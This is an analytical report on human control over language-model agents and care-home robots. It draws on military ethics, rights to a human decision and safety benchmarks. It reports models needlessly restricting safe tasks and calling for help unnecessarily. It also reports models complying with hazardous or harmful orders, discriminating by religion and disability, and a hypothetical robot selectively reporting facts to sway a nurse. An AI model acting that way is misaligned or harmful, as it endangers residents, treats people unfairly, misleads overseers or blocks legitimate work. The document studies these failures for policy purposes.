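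The agent's other features make it harder to understand and correct. When it interprets a vague report, the operator may not be able to tell how it did so. When it breaks an order into sub-goals and reorders them as events unfold, it changes the commander's intended plan. Because its memory affects its choices, it may respond differently to two situations that look identical to an observer, who can't tell whether the agent knew something extra or made a mistake.

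Davidovic requires at minimum that human judgement be a key part of the explanation and justification of what happened, though she doesn't demand that people make every decision. She argues that human judgement falls short of this minimum if an agent selects and interprets the evidence that determines who gets killed. She concludes that armies cannot justifiably use some of these agents in lethal operations, now or in the foreseeable future, though other agents may be compatible with human control.

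Davidovic considers the reply that people exercise their judgement earlier, when they design and test the agent. She accepts that this can sometimes be enough, but thinks the agent's shifting sub-goals and memory put the outcome too far from anything its developers or commanders intended. Another reply is that people could watch the agent as it works. She doubts anyone could keep up with the volume of its decisions without another AI tool, which would have to interpret things too. She leaves open whether people overseeing such a tool would be enough.

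Most armies would probably reply that a human still approves the strike. Davidovic answers with the case of a prosecutor who charges an innocent man because a police officer told her that the man had a gun and was nearby, but left out his alibi, which was on video. The prosecutor signed the papers, but the officer's choice of evidence was the main reason for the charge. Sparrow made a similar point in 2007 about fighter pilots who rely on a computer to label other aircraft as friend or foe.

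The example is persuasive, but it also shows a weakness in Davidovic's argument. The person who withheld the evidence was human, and commanders have always depended on analysts who decide what to pass on. So a commander's being several steps away from the facts can't be the whole problem. Unlike a machine, an analyst has duties, can explain what she left out and can be punished for hiding it. Davidovic's argument therefore also depends on the argument about responsibility gaps, and anyone who thinks indirect blame closes those gaps has less reason to accept her conclusion.

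She thinks a ban is unrealistic because armies are already building, testing or buying such agents, and makes four proposals instead. Governments should stop treating human judgement as the main safeguard where it can have no real effect, since a token sign-off is "window dressing" that distracts from better protections. Developers should find new ways to test agents, including in realistic conditions and with the people who will use them. Armies should require stronger oversight mechanisms, including limits that no language model interprets. Policymakers should decide how far human judgement may be from the outcome, depending on whether they want it for safety, responsibility, dignity or the stability of institutions.

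### From the battlefield to the care home

All four features are present in an ordinary household or care-home robot.

| Feature | Battlefield agent | Care-home robot |
|---|---|---|
| Initiative | Sends another drone instead of asking the operator | Looks at the pills again instead of calling the care worker |
| Interpretation | Works out what a vague patrol report implies | Works out whether "tidy" includes the letters |
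| Sub-goals | Turns an order to control the airspace into a changing list of tasks | Adds finding Mrs Harris's glasses to getting her ready for lunch |
| Memory | Treats a radar pattern as a threat because a similar one preceded an ambush | Ignores Mr Dunn because he called out for no reason yesterday |

Davidovic's account of how authority moves to the machine applies almost unchanged to civilian robots. Her conclusion doesn't, because it also depends on the requirement of human judgement over lethal force, which she finds in nearly every policy proposal on AI weapons. Nobody has agreed to a similar requirement for tidying. It is fine for a robot to decide by itself that "tidy" includes throwing out an old newspaper, even though human judgement may then play little part in explaining why the newspaper is gone.

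People can also oversee a robot more easily in a care home than in an army. The robot can usually wait ten minutes for an answer, while a delay that long in combat could lose a battle. It makes far fewer consequential choices in a day than an agent sifting data from hundreds of sensors, so a manager could plausibly review them. And Mrs Harris is in the room, so she can see what the robot is doing and object.

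The argument is much stronger for serious decisions. Suppose the home requires a nurse to approve any restraint, and the robot reports that Mrs Harris is confused, unsteady and trying to leave her room. The nurse approves. If the robot left out that Mrs Harris said she needed the toilet, the nurse is in the same position as the prosecutor. A human would have made the decision in name, but the robot would largely have settled it by choosing which facts to report. The nurse needs some evidence that the robot didn't select, for instance by speaking to Mrs Harris over the robot's microphone before deciding.

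Davidovic's call for limits that no language model interprets is practical here too. The instruction "Call someone if a resident seems unwell" leaves the robot to decide what counts as unwell. With a call button that rings the care worker's phone without going through the planner, Mr Dunn could get help even if the robot's memory listed him as someone who calls out for no reason.

### Better tracking, weaker tracing

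The same abilities that worry Davidovic could bring robots closer to meeting one of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's conditions, that a system track the reasons that matter. In 2018 they agreed with critics that the robots of the time couldn't do this in war. A language model can respond to a far wider range of reasons than those robots could. In Davidovic's hostage example, the commander gets a new reason mid-operation, and the system changes what it is looking for.

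Tracing may get harder for the same reason. In an afternoon, a manager can learn everything a cup-collecting robot does, but she can't do that with a robot that responds to tone of voice, handwriting, the time of day and what happened days earlier.

| Robot | Tracking | Tracing |
|---|---|---|
| Programmed to bin any paper on the floor | Poor: ignores who wrote it and what Mrs Harris says | Strong: the manager can understand the rule in a minute |
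| Language model decides what to bin | Better: can recognise a personal letter and respond to "no" | Weaker: few people know when it will misjudge |
| Language model tidies, but all paper goes in a tray | Good for most of the room, and Mrs Harris decides about the letters | Stronger: the manager need not predict how it judges letters |

However, tracing doesn't require anyone to predict each choice. A ward manager answers for a new nurse without knowing what he will do at every bedside. She has a good idea of how nurses go wrong because she has worked with many of them. A language model's mistakes are less familiar. It might interpret a subtle complaint correctly and then mistake a pill for a sweet, which would surprise someone who judged it by the standards of a person. To answer for a robot run by such a model, the manager needs test results for the particular jobs she gives it, and new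 results when the developer updates the model. Even then, two robots that passed the same tests in January may behave differently by June because of what each has stored in memory.

The robot's ability to explain itself may help, since a manager can ask a language model why it threw away a letter, but can't ask a lift why it did something. But she would be wise to check the answer against the recordings.

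On this view, a robot that judges better may deserve less authority than a simpler one if nobody understands well enough how the better robot fails. People who want each decision to go to whoever makes it better will find this perverse, and for letters they have a point. If the language model would lose two letters a year and the simple robot twenty, most residents would prefer the language model, even if the manager fully understood only the simple robot. Medicines are different because a rare and unfamiliar error could kill someone, and a home's staff are unlikely to anticipate that error if they don't know how the robot fails.

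On the third view, a decision stays with humans until the robot responds adequately to the reasons that matter for that decision, and a particular person understands the robot's weaknesses, accepts responsibility for its use and can take the job away from it. The view therefore doesn't produce a fixed list of reserved decisions. One care home might meet these conditions for giving out pills while another, with the same robot but an untrained manager, does not.

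The conditions also don't specify whose reasons the robot should respond to. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say only that the reasons must be human and relevant to the situation, and accept that people will disagree about which reasons those are. If Mrs Harris wants her sister's letters thrown away and her daughter wants to keep them, a robot could obey either of them and still be under meaningful human control.

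## The case for letting the people affected choose what to delegate

People who hold the fourth view would say the robot should obey Mrs Harris rather than her daughter, because the letters belong to Mrs Harris. She also decides whether the robot may sort her letters in future without asking. She might reserve that decision even if Mr Dunn, across the corridor, happily delegates the sorting of his own letters to the robot.

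On this view, the people who have to live with the result set the limit on what a robot may decide. They can take the kind of decision and the robot's skill into account, but they are not bound by either.

### Keeping the power to decide who decides

Floridi, Cowls and colleagues (2018) concluded in *AI4People* that humans should always keep the power to decide which decisions to make themselves. They wrote that people may hand a decision over for a strong enough reason, such as the machine's being more effective, but should be able to take it back, as a pilot can by switching off the autopilot. Floridi and colleagues compared six sets of AI principles with the principles of medical ethics, one of which is that patients may decide about their own treatment. People who use AI give up some of that power willingly, whereas patients usually lose it against their will, for instance when an illness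 leaves them unable to think clearly.

To choose well, people also need to know how the machine would act in their place. Some have less power to choose than others, because a small group designs systems that affect nearly everyone. Floridi and colleagues therefore wanted governments, companies and the public to work out together which tasks AI should not take over.

The principle doesn't specify which humans keep the power. If the care home's owner decides what the robot may do with Mrs Harris's letters, a human is still in charge, but Mrs Harris is the one who will miss the letters if they are gone. The fourth view depends on the narrower claim that the power belongs to the people affected.

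Designers make some of these choices before a robot arrives. In *Who Does What?*, Chappidi, Singh and Krauze (2026) reviewed 113 papers on decisions that people make with help from language models, and found 17 recurring ways of dividing the work. They tried different arrangements on real diagnostic cases and found that the choice of arrangement could change both the model's output and the decision. Mrs Harris didn't choose her robot's role, and she may not know that someone else did.

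### Can the robot decide when to ask?

Mrs Harris might tire of questions and tell the robot, "Only ask me when it matters." She is using her power to choose what to delegate, but she is also giving part of that power to the planner, which now decides whether a letter from the bank matters enough to ask her about.

People give each other this sort of authority all the time. A manager who tells her assistant to put through only urgent calls can still look at the list of callers later and change the instruction. Mrs Harris would need what Kuflik calls background oversight of the robot. She could ask it what it threw away today, and if the bag stayed in her room overnight, she could check its answer.

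But she is no longer in charge if she also delegates the power to take decisions back. Suppose she says, "Leave my letters alone from now on." If the planner may decide whether she means it, it could attribute her words to tiredness and keep handling the letters. Her instruction should therefore take effect at once, even if the planner has good reason to doubt that she means it.

That rule does little harm with letters, but it can be dangerous elsewhere. Suppose that in March Mrs Harris, who sometimes wakes up confused, asks the robot to block the way to the stairs at night, whatever she says at the time. At two one morning in June, she tells it to move. Floridi and colleagues approve of people using technology to hold themselves to earlier choices, such as by setting an alarm clock. Obeying her now might defeat the purpose of her request in March, but refusing might obstruct a woman who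 has simply changed her mind. The robot could delay her while it calls a nurse, but it shouldn't be the one to choose between her two instructions.

### A right to a human decision

Many governments' AI guidelines support a legal version of this power, including those of the African Union, China, the European Union and the United States, according to *The right to human decision* (2026). The paper describes three possible forms: a right to contest a machine's decision before a human reviewer, a right to opt out in advance and have a human decide, and a right to exclude machines from certain decisions altogether. The first two leave the choice with the person affected, while exclusion makes it for everyone and so is closer to the view that some decisions belong to humans however skilled the machine is. The best-known example of such a right is Article 22 of the EU's data protection law. *From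 digital rights to international human rights*, from the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI, discusses the disputed claim that digital rights like this one are becoming human rights.

One argument for the right goes like this:

1. People should be able to give their reasons before someone settles a decision that seriously affects them.
2. A machine considers only the kinds of facts that its designers anticipated.
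3. A human can listen to reasons that nobody anticipated.
4. Therefore people should be able to demand a human decision.

*A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) cites an example from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil. An automated background check wrongly flagged Catherine Taylor, a woman in Arkansas, and she was refused help with housing. The mistake was found only because one official took the trouble to investigate.

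Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, rejects a general right to a human decision when the state gives someone a benefit or imposes a burden, as in welfare and bail cases. He thinks machines usually make fewer errors than people on tasks that both can do. He also doubts that a human decision is always more dignified, because it can expose a person's failings to a powerful stranger, who may come to dislike that person.

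Huq's main reply to the argument above is that human review can add errors as well as remove them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a program rejects 200 housing applicants, 20 of them wrongly. Fifteen of those 20 appeal, and the reviewer corrects 10 of the mistakes. But 60 of the 180 whom the program rightly rejected also appeal, and the reviewer wrongly accepts 15. That leaves 10 wrongful rejections and 15 wrongful acceptances, or 25 errors instead of the original 20. Huq adds that wealth or education may be a better predictor of who appeals than the merits of the case.

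The number of errors isn't quite enough to judge the appeals by, because some errors do more harm than others. If wrongly refusing someone a home is twice as bad as housing someone who doesn't qualify, the appeals reduce the total harm from 40 units to 35. But if homes are scarce, each wrong acceptance takes a place from someone who does qualify, and the total rises to 50.

Huq cites some evidence that human discretion can make decisions worse. After the US Supreme Court made federal sentencing guidelines non-binding in 2005, differences in sentencing between judges grew sharply, almost doubling in some places. A study found that probation officers' changes to a risk assessment made it less accurate overall. Huq would therefore give people a right to a well-calibrated machine decision. The machine would have to be trained on sound data, meet the usual standards of its industry, and respect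 due process, privacy and equality. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong* makes the same proposal and recommends that reviewers look at a system's overall performance as well as single cases.

The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* still considers Huq's analysis the most significant on the subject, but notes that AI has changed dramatically since 2020. Language models have weakened the argument for the right in one way, because a planner can now take account of reasons its designers never thought of. They have also cast doubt on Huq's own view that machines would, for the foreseeable future, be unsuitable for decisions with an ethical element, such as weighing Mrs Harris's health against her nap.

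His criticism is more convincing for welfare offices than for Mrs Harris's room. When a court wrongly overrules a machine about bail, a stranger may become the victim of a violent crime. If Mrs Harris keeps the robot away from her letters and then loses one, the loss is mostly hers. The standard for calibrating the robot is also unclear. A bail program predicts an event that either happens or doesn't, but a robot tidying her room has to predict what she wants, and it could match the average resident's wishes perfectly and still be wrong about hers. For personal matters like this, calibrating the robot well would often mean asking her.

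### What people say they would hand over

*People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (Bigman and Gray, 2018) found that people wanted to hand over very few moral decisions to machines. In one of its nine studies, 242 people from the United States and Canada rated how acceptable it was for a human driver or a computer program to make life-and-death decisions in a car. On a five-point scale, the driver scored 4.33 and the program 2.80. In another study, participants found a decision to give a child a risky operation less acceptable from a computer (2.71) than from a doctor (3.43), even though the operation turned out well. People objected to machines making these decisions partly because they thought machines were less able to think and feel.

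Respondents were much more open to a machine advising than deciding. Of 100 people asked about the operation, 4 wanted the computer to decide, 32 wanted the doctor to, and 64 wanted the doctor to decide after hearing the computer's recommendation.

Bigman and Gray found that a computer's success rate affected people's judgments when they could compare it with a doctor. The share of participants who chose the computer rose from 7% when both had a 75% success rate to 72% when the computer's rate was 95%. But when each person rated only one decision maker, a 95% success rate made the computer no more acceptable than a 75% rate did. A care home might therefore get opposite answers by asking residents "May the robot do this?" and "Would you rather have the robot or the night nurse?" The second question is better because residents will get one or the other, but the home would need honest figures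 for both.

Lubars and Tan covered a wider range of decisions in *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do* (2019). They collected 992 usable responses about 100 tasks, from medical diagnosis to cleaning the house. The options were no AI, AI that helps a person, AI that leads with a person's help, and full automation. People most often preferred AI that helps a person, and no task had an average preference for full automation.

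Lubars and Tan expected four factors to matter: how motivated people are to do the task, how difficult it is, how risky it is, and how much they trust the machine. Trust mattered most. Belief in the machine's ability correlated with willingness to delegate at 0.52 among people imagining doing the task themselves, and at 0.59 among people imagining asking someone else to do it (1 would be a perfect correlation). People were less willing to delegate tasks that needed social skills or creativity. Risk and motivation had no statistically significant effect after adjustment for the number of comparisons, which is surprising because so much of the debate is about risk.

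People also disagreed a great deal. Agreement among those who imagined doing the tasks themselves was 0.063, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. House cleaning was one of the most disputed tasks. Only about five people rated each task in each version, so the average for each task is rough. But the disagreement supports the fourth view, because any single list of household decisions for robots would go against what many people want.

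Later work suggests that people object to some ways of making decisions, as well as to machines making them. In *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian and distrust utilitarian moral advisors*, Myers and Everett (2025) ran four studies with 2,604 people. A utilitarian adviser recommends whatever produces the best total outcome, even if it leaves one person worse off. If people expect machines to reason like that, Mrs Harris may fear that a robot will sacrifice her comfort for everyone else's convenience.

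The Psychology of Technology Institute reports Michael Laakasuo's finding that people may be more willing to accept disobedience from a robot than from a human when the aim is to protect a patient's autonomy. The Institute is cautious about whether the finding is reliable, but if it is, people may mind a robot's moral decisions less when the robot is protecting someone's right to choose.

Most of these participants were judging an imaginary robot from a short description, and a month with a real one could change their minds in either direction. Even if a large majority opposed robots, that would not give anyone the authority to refuse one on Mrs Harris's behalf.

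### Five people and one robot

Choosing what to delegate is simple only when the choice affects one person. Suppose the care home wants its robot to check on residents at night, and five people want different limits on these checks.

| Person | What they want | What they can decide on this view |
|---|---|---|
| Mrs Harris | No robot in her room between ten and seven | Whether it comes in |
| Her daughter | A check every hour | Nothing, unless her mother can no longer decide and she has the authority to act for her |
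| The night nurse | Fewer rounds, and no calls about trivial things | How the robot may direct or interrupt her work, within her duties |
| The owner | The same settings in every room | Whether to offer the robot, and which jobs to forbid it |
| Mr Dunn's wife, who visits in the evening | No filming | Whether it keeps recordings of her |

The daughter is affected too, because she would grieve if her mother fell and nobody came. But her mother would be the one lying on the floor or being woken every hour. The daughter can try to persuade her, perhaps by suggesting a bedside sensor that calls the nurse without filming anything.

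Mrs Harris can refuse the robot, but she can't require the nurse to come every hour instead, because that would take the nurse away from other residents. Staff may also have a personal interest in what she chooses. Huq mentions a nurses' union that urged patients to insist on human judgement. That could be good advice, and it also protects nurses' jobs.

The robot can take over a decision about Mrs Harris's care only if both she and the owner of the home agree, and otherwise a human keeps it. If she wants the robot to hand her pills without a nurse, the owner may refuse, since the home would be responsible for an overdose. If she doesn't want the robot in her room, the owner can't send it in just because every other room has one.

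Mr Dunn's wife never agreed to live with a robot. It would be unreasonable for her to stop the robot from using its camera in the corridor, because it might then run into her, but it doesn't need to keep the footage to avoid her.

Individual consent can't settle decisions that affect several people, such as whom the robot helps first when two residents call. The residents could agree on a rule, for example that a possible fall comes before everything else. A simple vote would be risky, because the others might choose to put Mr Dunn last because he calls out so often. They would need a rule that they could all accept without knowing which of them would fall next.

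### Consent that is uninformed, pressured or worn down

Mrs Harris may say yes without knowing what she is agreeing to. Even a robot with an excellent record could have an attitude to risk that she would hate. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared five models with 360 people on three psychological tests. In one, players bet on whether a coin was in a red or a blue box. People bet cautiously when the odds were close to even and bet more when the odds improved. Two of the top-scoring models bet about 90% of what they had whatever the odds, while another rarely bet more than 30%. Those models are now old, but when the care home chooses a planner, it still chooses an attitude to risk.

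Defenders of the fourth view can reply that patients consent to operations without understanding surgery. The home could show Mrs Harris what the robot would do in a dozen ordinary situations, such as a late pill or a letter on the floor, and ask for her consent again after any update that changes what it would do. She would not know everything about the robot, but she would know more about what she was agreeing to than most people do when they accept a new phone's terms.

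Pressure is harder to deal with. If a room without a robot costs £200 a week more, or the only free bed is in a home that requires one, a resident's signature is weak evidence of what she wants. Huq doubts that individual rights do much to correct such imbalances of power. He points to privacy, where people often accept a small reward now in return for a lasting loss, and value their privacy differently depending on whether they are selling it or paying to protect it. One answer is for residents to negotiate together, since an owner can ignore one old woman more easily than forty families. Another is to require homes to offer a human alternative at the same price, though everyone would then share the cost.

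Even if nobody presses her, Mrs Harris could come to delegate more than she chose to because it is convenient. Floridi and colleagues warn that people may change their behaviour to suit the routines that make automation work. She might start leaving her letters in a tray because the robot handles them better there, then stop reading them because it tells her which ones matter. After a year she could still take the job back, but she might no longer know which bills were due. The home could let her permissions lapse every three months unless she renewed them, and have her sort the post herself for a week before she decided. Some residents would find that irritating and should be free to choose a longer interval.

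Many decisions also affect people who never agreed to anything. In 2018 the city of Flint, Michigan, gave up a machine-learning tool that was very good at finding defective water pipes. According to Huq, the city did so under community pressure, and the people whose judgement replaced the tool found defective pipes far less often. The community had influenced the decision, but the pipes also served children and neighbours who had no say. Defenders of the fourth view can say that a person has authority only over risks to herself, and that shared risks need a public decision with protection for those who can't take part.

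That reply makes the view less simple, because someone has to set the minimum protection, and it can't be the people it covers. A new resident who arrives unconscious from hospital can't say whether the robot may watch over her that night, so the home has to choose for her and ask her when she wakes up.

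## How well language-model robots judge risk, fairness and priority

A care home's managers should find out how well a robot judges risk, fairness and priority before they let it watch over a resident who can't yet speak for herself. Evidence about the robot's judgment matters most to people who would give each decision to whoever makes it better, human or robot.

Judging well takes several abilities that are easy to confuse. Suppose Mrs Harris gets up for lunch and there is water on the floor between her chair and the door. The robot has to notice that she could slip. It also has to plan around the danger, perhaps by drying the floor before it offers her its arm, and a robot that is excellent at noticing hazards could still fail to do this. If Mr Dunn calls out in the meantime, the robot has to weigh his claim to its help against hers.

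### Noticing a danger

In 2024, planners run by language models rarely refused hazardous orders. *SafeAgentBench* (Yin, Pang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine planner designs on 750 tasks in a simulated home. Of these tasks, 450 were hazardous, including 300 explicit orders such as "break the vase". With GPT-4 as the language model, six of the nine designs refused none of the explicit orders, and the other three refused 5%, 7% and 10%. Replacing GPT-4 with any of three open models changed the results by less than 3% on average. *SafeMind* (2025) reports a rerun with the later GPT-4o, in which existing designs still tended to comply.

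One of the nine designs never refused but achieved the harmful goal only 16% of the time. It also left 96% of the longest tasks unfinished, so its failures probably came from a lack of skill rather than from caution. A planner that never refuses becomes more dangerous as it gets better at completing tasks.

Refusals are a crude measure of a robot's judgement, because someone may have a good reason to ask it to break a vase, and most dangers in a care home don't come from orders. For *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025), Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, used AI to turn injury reports from American emergency departments into 319 written scenarios and 287 short videos. In one scenario, a three-year-old has a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth. The model has to pick the most likely injury, say how severe it would be, and judge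 whether a proposed action, such as telling the grandmother, would remove the risk. Five people answered the questions for each scenario, and the researchers dropped those where the answers differed too much.

The leading models of September 2025 (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1) identified the likely injury in an average of 92.3% of the written scenarios. They were worse at judging actions, and the best score for predicting an action's effect was 74%. They also recognised risks less accurately in video than in text, with accuracy 40% lower for GPT-5 and 27% lower for Claude Opus 4.1. This matters because a robot would have to recognise the risks on Mrs Harris's floor by sight, without a written description.

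Jindal and colleagues also tested whether models could apply a robot's physical limits to what they saw. They might tell a model that its robot could lift only 10 kg with each arm, show it a picture and ask it to point to the objects it could safely lift. Across 164 pictures, the models broke the stated limits between 38.6% and 75% of the time. A robot that misjudges what it can hold could drop a resident who is leaning on it. The test involved only questions about pictures, with no robot lifting anything.

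*CAPSafe* (Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues, 2026), a study by Toshiba researchers, tested nine models on dangers that depend on the situation. Wiping a stove burner, for example, is dangerous only when the burner is hot. Each model labelled 1,000 written descriptions of an action and its surroundings as safe or dangerous, and half of them were safe. Gemini 3 Pro caught 99.2% of the dangerous actions but also labelled 22.7% of the safe ones as dangerous. Qwen3-32B, a fairly small open model, had the highest overall accuracy, at 92.6%.

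The 10% and 99% results, two years apart, are not comparable because Yin and colleagues counted how often a planner refused during a task, while Farag and colleagues told the models to think about safety and asked them directly. Still, a good model can now recognise most common household dangers from an accurate description. Recognising them from a camera and avoiding false alarms remain difficult.

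### Planning around it

Farag and colleagues then gave the same nine models 243 household tasks. On average, a task took about 22 steps in a scene with 96 objects and 12 potential hazards. To microwave a slice of potato, for example, a model might have to take a metal spoon out of the microwave, choose a clean plate, avoid an expired potato and close the fridge afterwards. A simulator checked for hazards before every step and again at the end. A plan succeeded only if it completed the task without causing any hazard or leaving one in place.

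With no safety advice, Gemini 3 Pro completed 93.4% of the tasks but only 35.8% of them safely. Its safe completions rose to 78.2% when the researchers added examples of safe plans and written safety guidelines, and had the model check its plan before carrying it out. No other model reached 65%, and Qwen3-32B, the most accurate at labelling single actions, never got above 31.3%.

The size of that improvement suggests that a robot's safety depends heavily on what its maker and the care home write in its standing instructions. More caution can make a robot less useful. When GPT-5-mini checked its own plans, the share of plans without hazards rose from 60.9% to 70.0%, but the share that completed the task fell from 79.8% to 60.9%.

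These scores are too harsh in treating a cupboard left open at the end as a failure, just like a fire. Of Gemini 3 Pro's unsafe tasks, 62% failed because of something it left behind. The scores are also too generous, because the models received a perfect written inventory of the room, which no robot has. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the results may understate what current models can do.

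The best evidence on how well these models judge risk is *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), published in November, which tested sixteen models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, on 1,632 tasks. In 1,092 tasks the model saw a single image, and in the other 540 it saw a sequence of images, all taken from AI-generated videos. With a single image, the model had to choose whether to go ahead, proceed with precautions, ask a question or refuse. In the sequences, which show a task already under way, it could also fix a failure itself or call a person. An answer counted as fully correct only if the model chose the right response, identified any danger and proposed a workable next step. GPT-5 graded the explanations and next steps, and agreed with human graders about 93% of the time.

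The last two columns of the table are for single images.

| Model | Fully correct, single images | Fully correct, sequences | Went ahead when it should have refused, asked or taken precautions | Restricted a safe task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40.8% | 37.0% | 1.2% | 75.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 51.5% | 52.8% | 5.2% | 47.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 55.8% | 57.2% | 6.5% | 41.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 56.1% | 61.5% | 4.6% | 49.2% |

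The leading models now almost never accept harmful requests. Claude Opus 5.5 accepted none, and GPT-6 Astra accepted 0.4% in the single images and 1.3% in the sequences. They are more often too cautious. When a task was safe to do immediately, Claude Opus 5.5 did something else nearly half the time, which includes asking an unnecessary question or taking an unnecessary precaution as well as refusing. In the sequences, it also called for a person in 22.2% of the cases where it could have fixed the problem itself. People may stop using a robot that keeps them waiting for unnecessary checks.

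Cui and colleagues ran older and newer models on the same tasks, so their results are better evidence of progress than a comparison between studies. From Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.8 Flash, needless restrictions on single images fell from 75.4% to 47.0%, but the newer model also went ahead wrongly more often, so part of the drop reflects a greater tendency to go ahead rather than better judgment. The newer model did improve on the sequences, where needless restrictions fell from 52.6% to 31.6% and the rate of wrongly going ahead stayed at 10.2%.

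The models are still worse at planning for a danger than at noticing it. In some sequences, the right response was to proceed with precautions. Even when GPT-6 Astra chose that response and correctly identified the danger, its proposed handling failed 27.1% of the time. For Claude Opus 5.5, the figure was 20.2%. A similar failure in Mrs Harris's room would be a robot that sees the puddle and warns that she might slip, but only suggests walking slowly.

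We can't say that a machine decides better than people without a score for people, and Cui and colleagues come closest to providing one. Three experts judged 320 of the examples without seeing the official answers. Their majority vote matched the official response in 94.0% of the single-image tasks and 91.7% of the sequence tasks, while the best models chose the right response about 73% of the time. But these were robotics experts with time to think, and a care worker near the end of a night shift might do worse.

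The model inside a particular robot may also be much weaker than those in the table, so a buyer can learn little from Claude Opus 5.5's results about a home robot that runs a different model. Small models are attractive for robots because they respond quickly and can run on board. RoboBrain 2.0-7B, a small model built for robots, accepted 83.5% of the harmful requests in the sequences. After extra training on 40,000 examples, a small Qwen model accepted none of them, but it also restricted 71.9% of the safe tasks.

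A test of 1,632 tasks has a good chance of missing an error that happens once in 20,000 decisions, the error rate at which the machine in the earlier medicine example did more harm than the person. Cui and colleagues used generated images because staging real accidents is dangerous, and they plan to test real robots later. For now, the scores measure only what a model proposes, and a robot could still make a mistake while carrying out a sensible plan, such as spilling the tea.

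### Treating people differently because of who they are

A robot that handles puddles well may still treat people unfairly. The best-known evidence comes from *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (Azeem, Hundt and colleagues, 2024), which a robotics journal published in 2025. The researchers gave models a sentence describing a robot's job and a person, such as "a blind person", and measured how likely the model was to complete it in each of several ways. A security robot had to rate the person's risk as low, medium or high. Other robots had to decide how far away to stand, what facial expression to show, whom to rescue first or whom to ask for help with the cooking.

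GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B both discriminated when tested. GPT-3.5 rated blind and paralysed people low on trust as workmates, and it predicted with high confidence that the office of someone with ADHD would be dirty. It also gave a person a lower trust rating under the label "gypsy", which many Romani people consider a slur, than under the label "Romani". Mistral 7B rated Palestinian, Muslim and Middle Eastern people as high security risks, and its robot would have greeted Jewish, Muslim, Christian and Iraqi people with a look of disgust.

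Azeem and colleagues tested the safety of four chatbots from December 2023: Google's Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot, ChatGPT running GPT-3.5, and HuggingChat running Llama 2. The chatbots judged whether tasks for a robot were acceptable, including 31 harmful ones. HuggingChat accepted 10 of the harmful tasks, ChatGPT 8, Gemini 3 and Copilot 1. All four accepted taking away a person's mobility aid without permission. ChatGPT and HuggingChat rejected "sexual predation" by name but accepted an instruction to photograph a shower room every 15 minutes.

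The researchers ran each version of this test once and counted a model as unsafe if it failed even one task. That standard is sensible for deciding whether to stop and investigate, but it gives little information about how often a robot would do harm.

In Carnegie Mellon University's announcement, Lindahl (2025) wrote that all the models tended to discriminate, fell short on essential safety tests and agreed to at least one seriously harmful command. No model took both the discrimination and safety tests, so this statement combines two sets of results. The discrimination test used a version of GPT-3.5 that OpenAI released in 2022, and Mistral 7B came out in 2023. By late 2026, all the models in the study were about three or four years old, so the study is weak evidence about a robot that a care home might buy today.

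The safety results are probably more outdated than the discrimination results. Cui and colleagues found that leading models now reject nearly all harmful requests, though their tasks were different. But neither they nor Farag and colleagues measured whether a model treats a wheelchair user or a Muslim resident differently from anyone else. A model could therefore score very well on both benchmarks and still keep a robot farther from Jewish residents than from others.

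Testers can measure quite well whether a robot treats people differently by running the same scene twice and changing only the description of the person. Deciding which differences are unfair is harder, because a blind resident may need a spoken warning about a puddle that others don't. When GPT-3.5 had to choose someone to carry a heavy box, it almost always passed over the disabled person, whatever the disability. That would be considerate if the person had a broken arm, but deafness doesn't affect someone's ability to carry a box.

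The mobility-aid case is harder to catch because moving the aid can look like housework. A robot told to tidy Mrs Harris's room might put her walking frame out of the way in the corner, where she can't reach it. The frame isn't dangerous in itself, so the robot has to understand that she needs it to get around.

### Choosing whom to help first

In *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients*, Ng and Kasneci (2026) tested how language models would divide a robot's attention when two people or groups need it at once. They wrote nine dilemmas set in care, education and public services. In one, a robot can calm either three residents with dementia or one. In others, it must choose between a child and a grandparent who are both distressed, or between a chief executive and a homeless man who both need a rehabilitation session. The two sides always face comparable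 harm, so the choice depends on numbers, age or status.

The researchers put each dilemma to GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1, Mistral Large and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite in English, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish, for robots in the United States, China, Japan and Mexico. They used four styles of prompt, repeated each 100 times, and collected 57,600 decisions. All four models are now well behind the best models.

For comparison, Ng and Kasneci used the Moral Machine experiment, in which about 2.3 million people chose whom a self-driving car should spare in a crash. People in all four countries tended to favour the larger group, the younger person and the person of higher status, but to different degrees. The preference for saving the larger group scored 0.68 in the United States and 0 in Japan, on a scale where 0 is the weakest preference among 117 countries and 1 is the strongest.

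The measure tests whether a model's choices vary between countries in the same order as people's do. Suppose it helps the three residents in 90 of 100 runs in English and 60 of 100 in Japanese. That pair of countries is in the right order. If it helps them every time in both languages, the pair is a tie. The score over all pairs of countries is:

score = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) ÷ all pairs

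A score of 1 means the model's order always matches people's, and −1 means it is always reversed. The four models together scored 0.086, so they barely followed the differences between countries. Mistral Large did best with 0.315, and DeepSeek R1 scored −0.051. Asking the models to reason step by step didn't help. Adding examples of how people in each country tend to choose raised the score to 0.319, though such examples are a fairly large hint.

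The models were also rigid, making the same choice all 100 times in 52.4% of the combinations of model, dilemma, language and prompt. They disagreed with one another too. In the English dilemmas about status, DeepSeek R1 helped the higher-status person 3% of the time on average, while Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite did so 90% of the time. By choosing a model, a hospital's purchasing department could therefore unknowingly decide whether a robot helps a chief executive or a homeless patient first.

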